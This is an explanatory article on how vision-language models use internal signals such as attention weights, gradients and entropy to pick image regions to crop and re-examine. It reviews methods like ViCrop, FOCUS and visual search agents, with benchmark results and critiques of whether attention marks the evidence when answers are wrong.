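# How AI models use their own attention and other internal signals to decide where to look again

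## What it means for a model to look again

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. These models often misread small details, such as a sign beside a door that a person could easily read by zooming in. One remedy is to let the model look again. A program cuts out the relevant part of the photo, enlarges it, and gives it to the model along with the original photo and the question. The model's own signals, either numbers inside it or something it writes, determine which part to cut out, without human help. Text-only language models do much the same when they reread a passage or send a new search query.

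Most of these methods work at test time, while a finished model is answering. Some of the models have had extra training to use a second look.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model processes tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word. An image token is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents one small square of the picture, called a patch. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps from picture to answer. An image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small connecting network converts those vectors into the language model's format. The image tokens then go before the question's tokens, and the language model produces its answer one token at a time.

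Inside the language model the tokens pass through a stack of layers. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that much of this research uses, has 32. In each layer the tokens exchange information through attention, which Song, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Attention*, write in its standard form:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *q* is the query, a vector from the token that is gathering information. *K* and *V* hold a key vector and a value vector for every token it can draw on, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. Multiplying the query by each key and dividing by √*d* gives one score per token, which is high when the query and key match. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the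 result is a mix of their values in those proportions.

Each layer runs several such operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and weights. A model therefore has no single attention map. In LLaVA-1.5, every head in every layer assigns its own weights to the 576 image tokens, so determining "where the model is attending" requires choosing among heads and layers or averaging over them.

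### What a photo loses on the way in

The figure of 576 comes from the model's limited resolution. LLaVA-1.5 takes in pictures at 336 × 336 pixels and cuts them into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes a grid of 24 by 24. A photo 4,000 pixels wide has to shrink about twelvefold to fit, so a sign 120 pixels wide ends up about 10 pixels wide, less than one patch. The letters are already illegible when the encoder receives the image, so the language model cannot recover them by attending more to that patch.

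Cropping avoids this problem. Cutting a 480-pixel square around the sign from the original file and resizing it to 336 pixels makes the sign 84 pixels wide, so it spans six patches.

*Divide, Conquer and Combine* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by cropping wider and wider frames around the same objects and showing the crops to four models. As the frame widened, accuracy fell and the models' next-word predictions became less certain. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the detail lost when the image is shrunk. That loss probably explains most of the effect, though a wider frame also brings in more clutter.

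Feeding in the photo at full size takes a lot of computation. In 14-pixel patches, a photo of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels would need about 61,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that enlarging the input's width and height by a factor α multiplies the number of patches by α² and the attention computation by roughly α⁴, so doubling both takes roughly sixteen times as much attention computation.

Newer models nevertheless take in far more detail. Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) accepts images at their native resolution, uses more tokens for larger ones, and merges each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token. Users of Gemini 3 and 4 can set the resolution of each image, according to Google's *Media resolution* guide. Recent Claude models use up to 4,784 tokens per image, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. By default, OpenAI keeps images for GPT-6 Astra at their original size, up to 30,000 patches.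 The table applies these companies' published resizing rules to the same sign in the same 4,000 × 3,000 photo.

| Model and setting | Patch width (pixels) | Photo width after resizing | Sign width after resizing | Sign width in patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14 | 336 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Claude, standard tier | 28 | 1,269 | 38 | 1.4 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 28 | 2,212 | 66 | 2.4 |
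| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 32 | 512 | 15 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 32 | about 1,830 | 55 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 32 | 4,000 | 120 | 3.8 |

The threshold has moved but still exists. On Claude's high-resolution tier, a sign 50 pixels wide in the same photo would again end up narrower than a patch. GPT-6 Astra at its original setting keeps every pixel and uses 11,750 patches for the photo, but OpenAI still advises developers to enlarge small text.

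### The loop

Methods for looking again share a loop of five steps. The model first processes the original photo and question. This pass produces a signal, such as a set of attention weights or a line of text naming a location. A program, or the model itself, uses the signal to choose a region of the photo. The model then receives that region a second time, usually as an enlarged crop. Finally, the model answers again, and some systems repeat the loop many times before giving a final answer.

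*V*\* (Wu and Xie, 2023) was an early version. Its model judged whether the initial view was enough to answer the question. If not, the model listed the missing objects it needed to answer, and a second model searched for them by dividing the photo into smaller and smaller pieces. The system then stored the original image, crops of the objects and their coordinates in what Wu and Xie call a visual working memory, which the first model used to answer the question.

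In a long text, re-presentation may mean copying a passage to the end of the input or highlighting it where it stands. In search, it means dynamic retrieval, in which a system fetches new documents partway through an answer. When it searches and what it searches for depend on the model's state. Unlike the photo, a text isn't shrunk before the model reads it, so repeating a paragraph gives the model no new words, and any benefit must come from something else.

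### Three things people mean by "the model decides where to look"

Sometimes "looking again" means that code outside the model reads its attention weights and chooses where to look. Zhang and colleagues record the attention weight from the position where the answer starts to each image token, and a short program crops the area where the weights are high. The model produces these weights as a by-product of answering and doesn't choose the crop itself.

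Code can also read other internal signals. A gradient measures how much the probability of the model's preferred answer would change if a given pixel changed slightly, so it can point to a place. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 2 bits when four words are equally likely and 0 when the model is completely certain. On its own, it can prompt a second look but doesn't indicate where to look. Another option is hidden-state similarity, which compares vectors inside the model, such as those for the question and each paragraph. Attention is not entirely separate from other signals, since Zhang and colleagues also test a version that multiplies attention weights by gradients.

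In visual search agents, the model writes out where to look next. Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) built one, *Mini-o3*, to reproduce the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 model. On each turn, Mini-o3 writes a thought and then either a final answer or a box to crop. It gives the box as coordinates between 0 and 1 and names the image to crop, which may be the original or an earlier crop. A program then crops the image and adds the result to the conversation. A search agent for text writes a query instead of a box.

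Strictly speaking, a method uses attention to choose where to look again only if its code reads the attention weights. A model that writes coordinates also computes attention in every layer, but the box comes from the coordinates it writes and may not be where the attention weights are highest. Evidence that a model's attention falls on the right spot therefore does not show that the model would write the right coordinates.

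In *Gaze Attention*, Song and colleagues trained a model to pick a few regions of the image afresh for each word it generates. The model averages the keys in each region, compares the averages with the current query, and attends only to the regions that match best. In one setting, it attends to 72 of the 576 image tokens, plus four that summarise the whole picture. The model's attention directly determines where it looks, with no outside code or cropping. But the model gets no new pixels, so it could not recover the 10-pixel sign.

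### Correction, entrenchment and wasted looks

A correction is a second look that turns a wrong answer into a right one. Entrenchment happens when a mistaken first focus steers later looks, so that the error persists or grows stronger. Suppose a model is asked for the number on a shop's door, but its first pass settles on the door next to it. The crop then shows the neighbour's number clearly, and the model repeats its wrong answer with seemingly stronger evidence. A wasted look doesn't change the answer. It may confirm a right answer, or show a blank wall and leave a wrong answer in place. A look can also do damage by turning a right answer into a wrong one.

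An answer that is wrong before and wrong after could be a case of waste or of entrenchment, and the answers alone do not show which. One has to know what would have happened otherwise. Chen, Chen and Luximon (2026), in *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search*, get at this by replaying the same moment of a search twice, once with another look and once with an immediate answer. They define the value of looking again at state *h* as

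$$\tau(h) = R_{\text{rec}}(h) - R_{\text{skip}}(h) - \lambda c(h)$$

where the two *R* terms are the rewards with and without the extra look, and λ*c* is the look's cost. Of 883 extra looks that they tested this way, 279, or 31.6%, were worth taking. The others include harmless confirmations as well as looks that misled the model, so the figure gives no rate of entrenchment.

*Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with records of Mini-o3's searches. The researchers deleted the rounds in which the model had enlarged the wrong regions, then had it answer again from what was left. They report improvements, which suggests that keeping the mistaken looks in the context had been hurting its answers. This remedy requires someone to know which regions were wrong.

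### What the benchmarks measure

This research often uses four sets of test questions. V\*, from Wu and Xie, has questions about the attributes of small objects, or the relative position of two objects, in 191 photos averaging 2,246 × 1,582 pixels; people score 98.95%. TextVQA, which Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, has 45,336 questions that require reading text in everyday photos. HR-Bench, from Wang and colleagues, has questions similar to V\*'s on 200 photos at 8K resolution, and repeats them on 4K crops of those photos; people score 87%. VisualProbe, from Lai and colleagues, has 500 test questions, at three levels of difficulty, about small targets among many distractors. *InSight-o3* (2025) reports that the hard part of VisualProbe has 106 questions, on images averaging 4,944 × 3,980 pixels.

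Giving a model tools to look again evidently doesn't always improve its answers. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 77.0% on V\* without tools and 92.1% with a zoom tool, which leaves little room for improvement on that benchmark. On the hard VisualProbe questions, the same tool raised Sonnet 5's score from 26.4% to 60.4%, but OpenAI's GPT-6-luna gained nothing from tools, scoring 48.1% without them and 47.2% with them.

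All these scores measure final answers, so a higher score with a zoom tool does not prove that the contents of the crops helped. *VisualNeedle* (2026) therefore also tests whether success depends on what the tool returns.

### The argument for a second look

The case that looking again corrects errors rests on four premises.

1. The signal marks the evidence region, the part of the image or text that holds what the question needs, even when the model's answer is wrong.
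2. A second look at that region supplies something the first pass lacked.
3. The model can tell when it needs a second look.
4. The model uses what the look shows, and goes elsewhere if the look shows nothing useful.

If premise 1 held only for questions the model already gets right, cropping would help only where the model doesn't need it. Premise 2 is easy to accept when a sign has been shrunk to 10 pixels. It is harder to accept when the model kept the photo at full size, and harder still for a paragraph already in the context. A system can do without premise 3 by always looking twice, but then it does unnecessary work and risks changing right answers to wrong ones.

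Premise 4 matters most when premise 1 fails. Sarch and colleagues show an example in which their model zooms in on a related but wrong sign, one reading "100m", rejects it, and finds the right sign elsewhere in the image. A method that answers after a single crop can't make this correction, so if the signal points to the wrong sign, the model bases its answer on a sharp image of that sign.

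## Whether attention points to the evidence when the answer is wrong

Premise 1 has to hold even when the model's answer is wrong, and single examples that support it are easy to find. When Zhang and colleagues asked BLIP-2, an early vision-language model, about a word in a photo, it answered "ama" instead of "moma". It had evidently picked up part of the word, so it probably attended to the right place but misread it.

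Whether this is typical is harder to establish. Raw attention weights are a poor guide, because some patches get high weights whatever the question.

### Relative attention

Zhang and colleagues correct for this by running the model twice on the same image. They record the attention that each patch gets from the position where the answer starts, once with the real question *q* and once with a generic instruction *q′*, "Write a general description of the image." Dividing the first set of weights by the second, patch by patch, gives the relative attention:

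$$A_{\text{rel}}(x, q) = \frac{A(x, q)}{A(x, q')}$$

Here *x* is the image and *A* is the attention in one layer, averaged over its heads. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary image of four patches. The weights add up to less than one because the rest of the attention goes to text tokens.

| Patch | Attention with the question | Attention with the generic instruction | Relative attention |
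|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Sign | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Door | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Sky | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The corner gets five times as much raw attention as the sign. But the sign has higher relative attention, because the question raised its weight sixfold and left the corner's unchanged. This ratio can be misleading too, because a patch whose weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0006 also scores 6, even though the model hardly attends to it at either weight.

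The attention ratio for each question and layer is the total relative attention inside the annotated box around the answer, divided by the average total for all boxes of that size in the image. If a box is one patch, the sign's ratio is 6 divided by 2.075 (the average of the four scores), or about 2.9. A ratio of 1 means the annotated box gets the same relative attention as the average box.

Zhang and colleagues computed the ratio on TextVQA's validation questions for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5. In all four models the average was well above 1 in most layers, and it was similar for right and wrong answers.

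### Seeing but not believing

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tracked how attention changes across a model's layers. In LLaVA-1.5, image tokens get less attention per token than text tokens at every layer. Early layers attend overwhelmingly to the question, and later layers attend more to the image than early ones do. The first layer spreads its image attention almost evenly, while layers 16 to 26 or so concentrate it on a few small areas that match the evidence people have marked. Liu and colleagues found the same concentration in several model families when the answer was wrong, and named the pattern "seeing but not believing".

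They then built a highlighting method on it, which first selects the best layers. They score each layer by its AUROC on 100 TextVQA questions with annotated evidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch gets more attention than a randomly chosen non-evidence patch, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They keep the top 10% of layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, these are layers 14, 15, 17 and 19, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on those questions, against 0.84 for all 32 layers.

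For a new question, the method averages the attention maps of the chosen layers, removes isolated spikes and blurs the result into a smooth mask *ẽ*. It then darkens the image *I* wherever the mask is low:

$$\hat{I} = \left(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{e}\right) I$$

With α set to 0.5, a pixel with a mask value of 1 keeps its brightness and a pixel with a value of 0 loses half of it. The model then answers from the darkened image.

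On four sets of questions about text in photos, documents, receipts and infographics, this raised exact-match accuracy by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. The 7B version of LLaVA-NeXT gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%. We can't infer much from that gain about whether LLaVA-NeXT's own attention finds the evidence, because Liu and colleagues ran out of memory when extracting that attention and used Qwen2.5-VL's instead. They did the same for InternVL3.5. The four models that used their own attention maps gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

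The highlighted runs also used a different prompt, which told the model to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction alone could help when the answer is a string of text in the image. A control prompt that only asked the model to focus on relevant evidence changed accuracy by less than a point, but it didn't include the instruction about words, so some of the gain may come from that instruction.

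Newer models show much the same attention pattern. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pages of text as images to four of them, including Qwen3-VL-8B. In roughly the first half of the layers, patches containing the evidence got no more attention than others. From the middle layers on, they got much more, by almost as large a margin for wrong answers as for right ones. The modest gap between right and wrong answers was most visible in GLM-4.1V and Glyph, a model trained from it.

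Zeng and colleagues also redrew the pages with the annotated evidence in type 1.5 times as large. Of 1,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 219 it had previously got wrong, missed 55 it had previously got right, and got 466 wrong both times. So about two-thirds of the original errors remained even when the evidence was exactly located and enlarged.

Some of these errors probably have nothing to do with where the model looks. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recognises a pale tussock moth, a species native to Asia and Europe, but gives its origin as the east coast of North America. Cropping the image around the moth would not give the model the fact it lacks.

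A model can also answer from memory instead of from the image. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested five leading models of the time on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs. The models counted perfectly on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones, and about three-quarters of their answers matched the familiar version. A model could make this mistake even while attending to the third leg.

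### Patches that draw attention whatever the question

The corner patch in the table represents a visual attention sink, which *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes as an image token that gets high attention although it is irrelevant to the text token in question. These sinks stay in the same places whatever the text. Their internal vectors have extremely large values in a few dimensions, the same ones as for the token that marks the start of the input, a known attention sink in language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a related finding that these networks may use some tokens as registers to collect information about the whole image. High attention to a register is not evidence that the image patch at its position is relevant.

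Relative attention handles attention sinks fairly well, since a patch that draws the same attention under both prompts scores 1. Liu and colleagues compare each patch with its neighbours and, if it scores more than ten times as high as each of them, replace its score with the neighbours' average. This catches an isolated spike but would miss two adjacent sinks.

### What an average can hide

A more serious objection is that these results are averages. Suppose a model gets ten questions wrong, with an attention ratio of 5 on half and 0.5 on the other half. The average is 2.75, which is above 1, yet on five questions the attention favours the wrong part of the image. A narrow confidence interval wouldn't reveal this, because it describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread between questions.

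AUROC can also overstate how well attention locates the evidence. The layers that Liu and colleagues selected for the smaller LLaVA model reached an AUROC of 0.84 on their four test sets. At that score, if a sign fills one of 576 patches, more than 90 other patches rank above it on average. Some will be next to the sign, where a crop would include them anyway, but others may be far from it.

*VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of the visual evidence behind models' answers, gives examples of attention missing the evidence. In some, attention falls on a related but wrong region. In others, it covers only part of the evidence or spreads over the whole image.

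The choice of benchmark probably also favors premise 1. TextVQA has many questions about small lettering, and LLaVA-1.5 answered only 39% correctly when the text took up less than 0.5% of the image, compared with 51% when it took up at least 5%. So many of its errors are probably of the "ama" kind, where the model found the word but couldn't read it. In a benchmark full of lookalike doors, the model would look in the wrong place more often, and the ratio for wrong answers might well be lower.

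*ConFoThinking* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) isolated errors of location. It had Qwen3-VL-8B write the coordinates of the region to enlarge in V\* images, then kept the cases in which the final answer was wrong and the overlap between the chosen box and the correct one was less than a tenth of their combined area. In the middle layers, attention still favoured the correct region on average. In the late layers, which produce the coordinates, it shifted towards the wrong box. This strongly supports premise 1, since the model had clearly chosen the wrong region, but the result is again an average.

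### Which layer to read

The drift in the late layers may explain a finding that seems to contradict the rest. Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, report that every model they tested gave little attention to the target object, and that models with more attention on the target were more accurate. They conclude that misplaced attention is a main cause of errors. But they measured attention only in the final layer, where it is often a poor guide to the evidence. The table gives the AUROC that Liu and colleagues measured for different layer choices, as percentages averaged over their four test sets.

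| Model | Final layer only | All layers | Later half | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 70.8 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 72.1 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 75.2 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 65.7 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 51.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 58.2 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 81.2 |

In the smaller Gemma model, the final layer is barely better than chance, while the selected layers reach 80. Some layers do hold the information, but identifying them takes examples with the evidence already marked. This weakens the idea that a model "knows" where to look.

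A hundred labeled examples are enough for the selection step, which is done only once per model. Averaging the later half of the layers requires no labels, but it lowers AUROC by 6 to 14 points in this table. When Liu and colleagues left the selection step out of their highlighting method, exact-match accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

Even a well-chosen layer isn't the best one for every question. In Wu, Xue and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 22 ranked first for attention to the target more often than any other layer, but on only 19.3% of questions. A layer can still point to the right place when it ranks second, even if that happens on most questions. Attention from a short phrase describing what to look for also fell on the target more strongly than attention from the full question, though in this test GPT-5 wrote the phrases after seeing the image.

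### When the question doesn't name its target

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding, where the answer options are themselves pictures. Unlike a question about the sign beside a door, these puzzles don't tell the model what to find, so it has to solve the problem before it can tell which part of the picture is the answer. When the model was right, the correct option got more attention than the others, 0.24 against 0.16. When it was wrong, the correct option got 0.18 and the others 0.17, a difference well within chance.

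Sinha and colleagues repeated the analysis with relative attention in case attention sinks had obscured the result. The correlation between attention and accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.41, but on wrong answers there was still no detectable preference for the correct option. They conclude that the models find the relevant region and fail to reason about it, but their results don't support the claim that the models find the region when they answer wrong.

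This is the clearest counterexample to premise 1, though it comes from a task where the premise was unlikely to hold. The model needs to look at every option in such a puzzle, and favouring the correct one would mean it had already solved the puzzle. Real photos can pose the same problem. If someone asks which of six shops is open latest, the evidence is spread over six signs, and no single patch stands out until the model has read them all.

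### Attending to something and using it

Researchers were already disputing whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2019 papers as landmarks in that dispute, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* and Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation*. The same doubt applies to images, because a model might give the sign a high weight and still take its answer from somewhere else.

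Later work tests this by interfering with the model. In Mann, Saravanan and colleagues' *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for Google's PaliGemma. Hiding any 30% of an image would probably lower accuracy, so the drop alone doesn't show that the patches with the most attention were the ones that mattered. Ou and colleagues scaled down Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the region holding the answer and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell from 14% to 11% when they halved that attention and to 3% when they removed it. They used only 100 questions, so the smaller drop could be noise, but the larger one suggests that the model uses that region.

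However, attention weights only set the proportions in which a model mixes the value vectors. In *Beyond Attention Maps*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the weights and the values using pairs of medical scans of the same patient, one plain and one taken with a contrast agent that makes lesions easier to see. They chose questions that a model got wrong from the plain scan and right from the enhanced one. The model's attention maps for the two scans were very similar. The researchers then copied either the attention weights or the values from one run into the other.

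On liver scans, replacing the attention weights in Qwen3-VL's plain-scan run with those from the enhanced scan raised accuracy by 22 points, and replacing the values raised it by 38. In the enhanced-scan run, using the plain scan's weights lowered accuracy by 8 points, and using its values lowered it by 25. The model had answered these questions wrong from the plain scan, so almost any change to that run could only help, and the difference between the two gains means more than either gain alone. Where the model attended had some effect, but the information it took from those places had a larger one.

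Attention can guide cropping without fully explaining why the model gave its answer, because a crop only needs a location. A signal can even provide that location without explaining the answer at all. *InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) found that a random readout of the model's output, with no connection to the meaning of the answer, could select regions about as well as entropy did.

### The form of premise 1 that survives

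Premise 1 tends to hold for questions that name something visible. In the middle-to-late layers, attention falls more on the evidence than on comparable parts of the image, and on average this is nearly as true when the answer is wrong. This makes a crop worth trying, though attention may still miss the right region on any single question. The tendency doesn't hold for tasks where finding the region is the hard part.

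The same result is a problem for premise 3, that the model can detect when it needs a second look. If attention looks much the same for right and wrong answers, it can't show which answers need checking. Mann and colleagues measured how concentrated attention was on 3,090 questions and found almost no correlation with accuracy (0.001 for the number of separate clusters and −0.012 for the spread). They measured the shape of the attention but not its location, so a tight focus on the neighbour's door would count the same as a tight focus on the right one. A classifier trained on attention from all the layers did better, with an AUROC of 0.725, so the maps contain some information about errors, but not in a form that anyone could see in a heatmap.

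## How an internal signal is turned into a crop

An attention map gives each image patch a number, but cropping the image requires a rectangle. ViCrop, which Zhang and colleagues built on their attention measurements, converts the map into a rectangle with a simple procedure and no training. Most later methods keep ViCrop's general plan and try to fix one of its weaknesses, so this section describes it in full.

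### Three possible maps

ViCrop can start from any of three maps. One is relative attention, which takes two passes through the model, one with the question and one with the generic instruction. ViCrop reads it from a single layer, which Zhang and colleagues picked using a small set of TextVQA questions (layer 14 for LLaVA-1.5). Averaging all the layers instead changed accuracy on TextVQA by about a point at most. Layer choice made a bigger difference to AUROC in *Seeing but Not Believing*, perhaps because AUROC depends on the ranking of every patch, while a crop only needs the strongest patches to be in roughly the right place.

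Gradient-weighted attention avoids the pass with the generic instruction. Let *v* be the log probability of the model's preferred first answer token. The program calculates how much *v* would change if each attention weight rose slightly, and multiplies the weight by that gradient:

$$v = \log \max_t p_t, \qquad \tilde{A} = A \odot \max\left(0, \frac{\partial v}{\partial A}\right)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Negative gradients become zero, because more attention there would make the model less sure of its answer. The gradient is computed for the answer the model already prefers, so if the model has wrongly settled on the neighbour's house number, the map may highlight whatever supports that number.

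The pure-gradient map uses the gradient of *v* at each pixel, without attention. This gradient is sometimes high in featureless areas like a blue sky, so the program finds edges and sets the gradient to zero where there is little detail. It then averages the result within each patch.

### From map to box

The remaining steps are the same for all three maps.

1. Take square windows of 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2 times the model's input resolution, measured in the pixels of the original image. For LLaVA-1.5 they run from 336 to 672 pixels.
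2. Slide each window over the map and keep the position where the values inside it have the largest sum.
3. For each size, compare that sum with the average sum at the adjacent positions. Choose the size with the largest difference.
4. Cut the chosen window out of the original file, resize it to the model's input resolution and encode it.
5. Put the crop's image tokens after those of the whole picture, add the question, and let the model answer.

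LLaVA-1.5 therefore reads 1,152 image tokens instead of 576. It keeps the whole picture, in case the question needs it.

Step 3 is there because a larger window nearly always has a larger sum. A version of the earlier sign example on a six-by-six grid of patches shows this. The sign covers the middle four patches, each with a relative attention of 6, and the remaining patches each have 1 to keep the sums simple.

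| Window | Largest sum | Average sum one patch away | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 × 3 | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| 4 × 4 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The 4 × 4 window has the largest sum, but it can shift by one patch in any direction and still contain the whole sign. The 2 × 2 window loses half the sign whichever way it shifts, so the program chooses it. If the sign covered most of the picture, a small window could shift around inside it with little change in its sum, and the rule would favour a larger window.

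The rule includes no check that the peak is the right one. If the neighbour's door covered four patches with a value of 7 each, its sum would be 28, and the window would be placed there.

### Photos too large for one map

In the earlier photo of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, the sign is narrower than one of LLaVA-1.5's patches, so it may not show up in the map. The images in V\* are also large, so Zhang and colleagues divide each one into blocks smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and compute a map for each block. They then join the maps and slide the windows over the result.

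The 4,000 × 3,000 photo would need twelve blocks. In a block 1,000 pixels wide, the sign is about 40 pixels wide after resizing, or nearly three patches, so the model is much more likely to detect it. But relative attention now takes 24 passes before the model starts its final answer.

### What ViCrop gained

The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in per cent and the seconds each map added on a graphics processor. The accuracy figures for V\* are with splitting, but the times probably leave it out.

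| Map | TextVQA | V\* | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.8 | 42.4 | none |
| Relative attention | 55.2 | 62.3 | 1.16 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.1 | 57.1 | 0.89 |
| Pure gradient | 51.7 | 46.1 | 2.36 |

Without splitting, relative attention reached only 47.6% on V\*. But with InstructBLIP, splitting lowered the V\* scores of both gradient methods by about five points.

LLaVA-1.5 took 0.17 seconds to write each answer token. Finding the crop with relative attention took about as long as writing seven more tokens, regardless of the answer's length. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the crop with outside vision models, including the object detector YOLO, but none raised LLaVA-1.5's TextVQA score by more than 1.6 points.

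On GQA, a set of questions mostly about larger objects, accuracy rose by only half a point. GQA's images average 578 pixels wide, so LLaVA-1.5 shrinks them by less than half and cropping restores little detail.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, as LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and newer models start from far higher scores. They still indicate how good the boxes were. When Zhang and colleagues cropped around annotated answers instead, accuracy on 4,370 TextVQA questions rose from about 47% to 64%, averaged over small, medium and large text. ViCrop's best map gained about eight points on the full set of 5,000, roughly half as much.

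### Evidence in more than one place

To tell whether a sign is left of a door, a model needs to see both objects, and a single box may contain only one. Zhang and colleagues report that ViCrop has particular difficulty with questions about relations and counting. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (Gröpl, Jung and colleagues, 2026) allows several boxes and uses a different signal to find them.

Their program takes the entropy *H* of the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer. It then works backwards through the model to find how sensitive *H* is to each image token:

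$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial H}{\partial u_i} \right\rVert_2$$

Here *u*ᵢ is the vector for image token *i* as it enters the language model. A high score means a small change to this patch would noticeably change the model's certainty.

To get boxes, the program blurs the map, sorts its values and sets a threshold at the sharpest bend in the sorted curve. It groups connected patches above the threshold into areas, adds up the scores in each area and draws a tight box around each of the two areas with the highest totals. The boxes can be any size, so the method doesn't depend on a fixed list of windows that may all be too tight or too loose.

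The use of entropy seems to matter little. When Gröpl and colleagues replaced it with the log probability of the top word, which is ViCrop's *v*, accuracy on V\* fell from 73.30% to 73.29%. The advantage over ViCrop's pure gradient more likely comes from taking the gradient at the image tokens instead of the pixels, and from how the program draws the boxes.

The program then repeats the procedure on the crops. After each round it measures how scattered the highlighted patches are in the most important view, using spatial entropy:

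$$H(M) = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

*P(C*ᵢ*)* is the share of highlighted patches that belong to connected area *i*. With twelve patches in one area and four in another, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the spatial entropy is 0.81 bits. If all sixteen are in one area, the entropy is 0. The program continues until the entropy stops falling.

On LLaVA-NeXT, this stopping rule reached 73.3% on V\*, while the best fixed number of rounds reached 66.0%. But spatial entropy measures only how compact the highlighted area is, so a single compact patch on the wrong door also scores 0.

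The number of boxes also affected accuracy. Adding one box raised LLaVA-NeXT's V\* accuracy from 57.6% to 69.6% but lowered its score on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, from 64.9 to 61.3. Two boxes raised the scores to 73.3 and 65.1. A third or fourth brought no consistent benefit. The parts of an answer are often in different places in a document, so a single box probably drew the model towards the wrong part of the evidence.

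Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the newer models tested, improved from 73.3% to 86.9% on V\*, barely improved on DocVQA, and lost 1.5 points on GQA. A single round takes one or two seconds per question, and the repeated version takes about three.

Gröpl and colleagues' comparison with ViCrop needs some care. On V\* with LLaVA-1.5, they report 56.0% for their own method and 47.6% for ViCrop without splitting, but ViCrop reached 62.3% with splitting. Their table also makes ViCrop appear to lower LLaVA-1.5's DocVQA score from 22.3 to 19.6. The 19.6 matches the result that Zhang and colleagues published, but they used a different scoring rule and reported it as an improvement from 16.0.

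### Working without stored attention weights

Many models now run on FlashAttention, fast code that computes the result of attention without storing the full table of weights, so ViCrop can't build its two attention maps. *FOCUS* (Zhong, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the value vectors of earlier tokens, which are still available because the model caches key and value vectors to avoid recomputing them as it generates text.

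FOCUS first has the model pick out the object that the question names, using a few worked examples in the prompt. It then runs the model on the image and a question about whether that object is present, such as "Is there a red car in the image?" For each word of the object's name, it computes the cosine similarity between that word's value vector and the value vector of every image token, which is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It combines each word's similarity maps from the later layers, then multiplies the combined maps for the different words. If a red door scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.2 for "car", its product is 0.18, while a red car that scores 0.8 for both gets 0.64.

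The program places small squares on the strongest points and grows each one until the average score inside falls below a threshold or the square reaches its maximum size. This is another way to avoid boxes that are too tight or too loose. The program then discards squares that overlap heavily, shows the model the remaining ones one at a time, and asks whether each contains the object. The model answers the question using the square that received the most confident yes, or several squares if the question names several objects.

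The map helps little without the checking. With LLaVA-1.5 on V\*, the map alone found the target only 38% of the time and raised accuracy from 47.6% to 51.3%. When the program also made up to eight checks, it found the target 77% of the time and accuracy reached 72.8%. Checking candidates from a random map raised accuracy only to 48.7%. So the map is a much better source of candidates than of a final choice, as one would expect if attention and similar signals point to the evidence only on average. A yes-or-no check can reject a crop with no object of the right kind, but it may well accept one that shows the wrong object of that kind.

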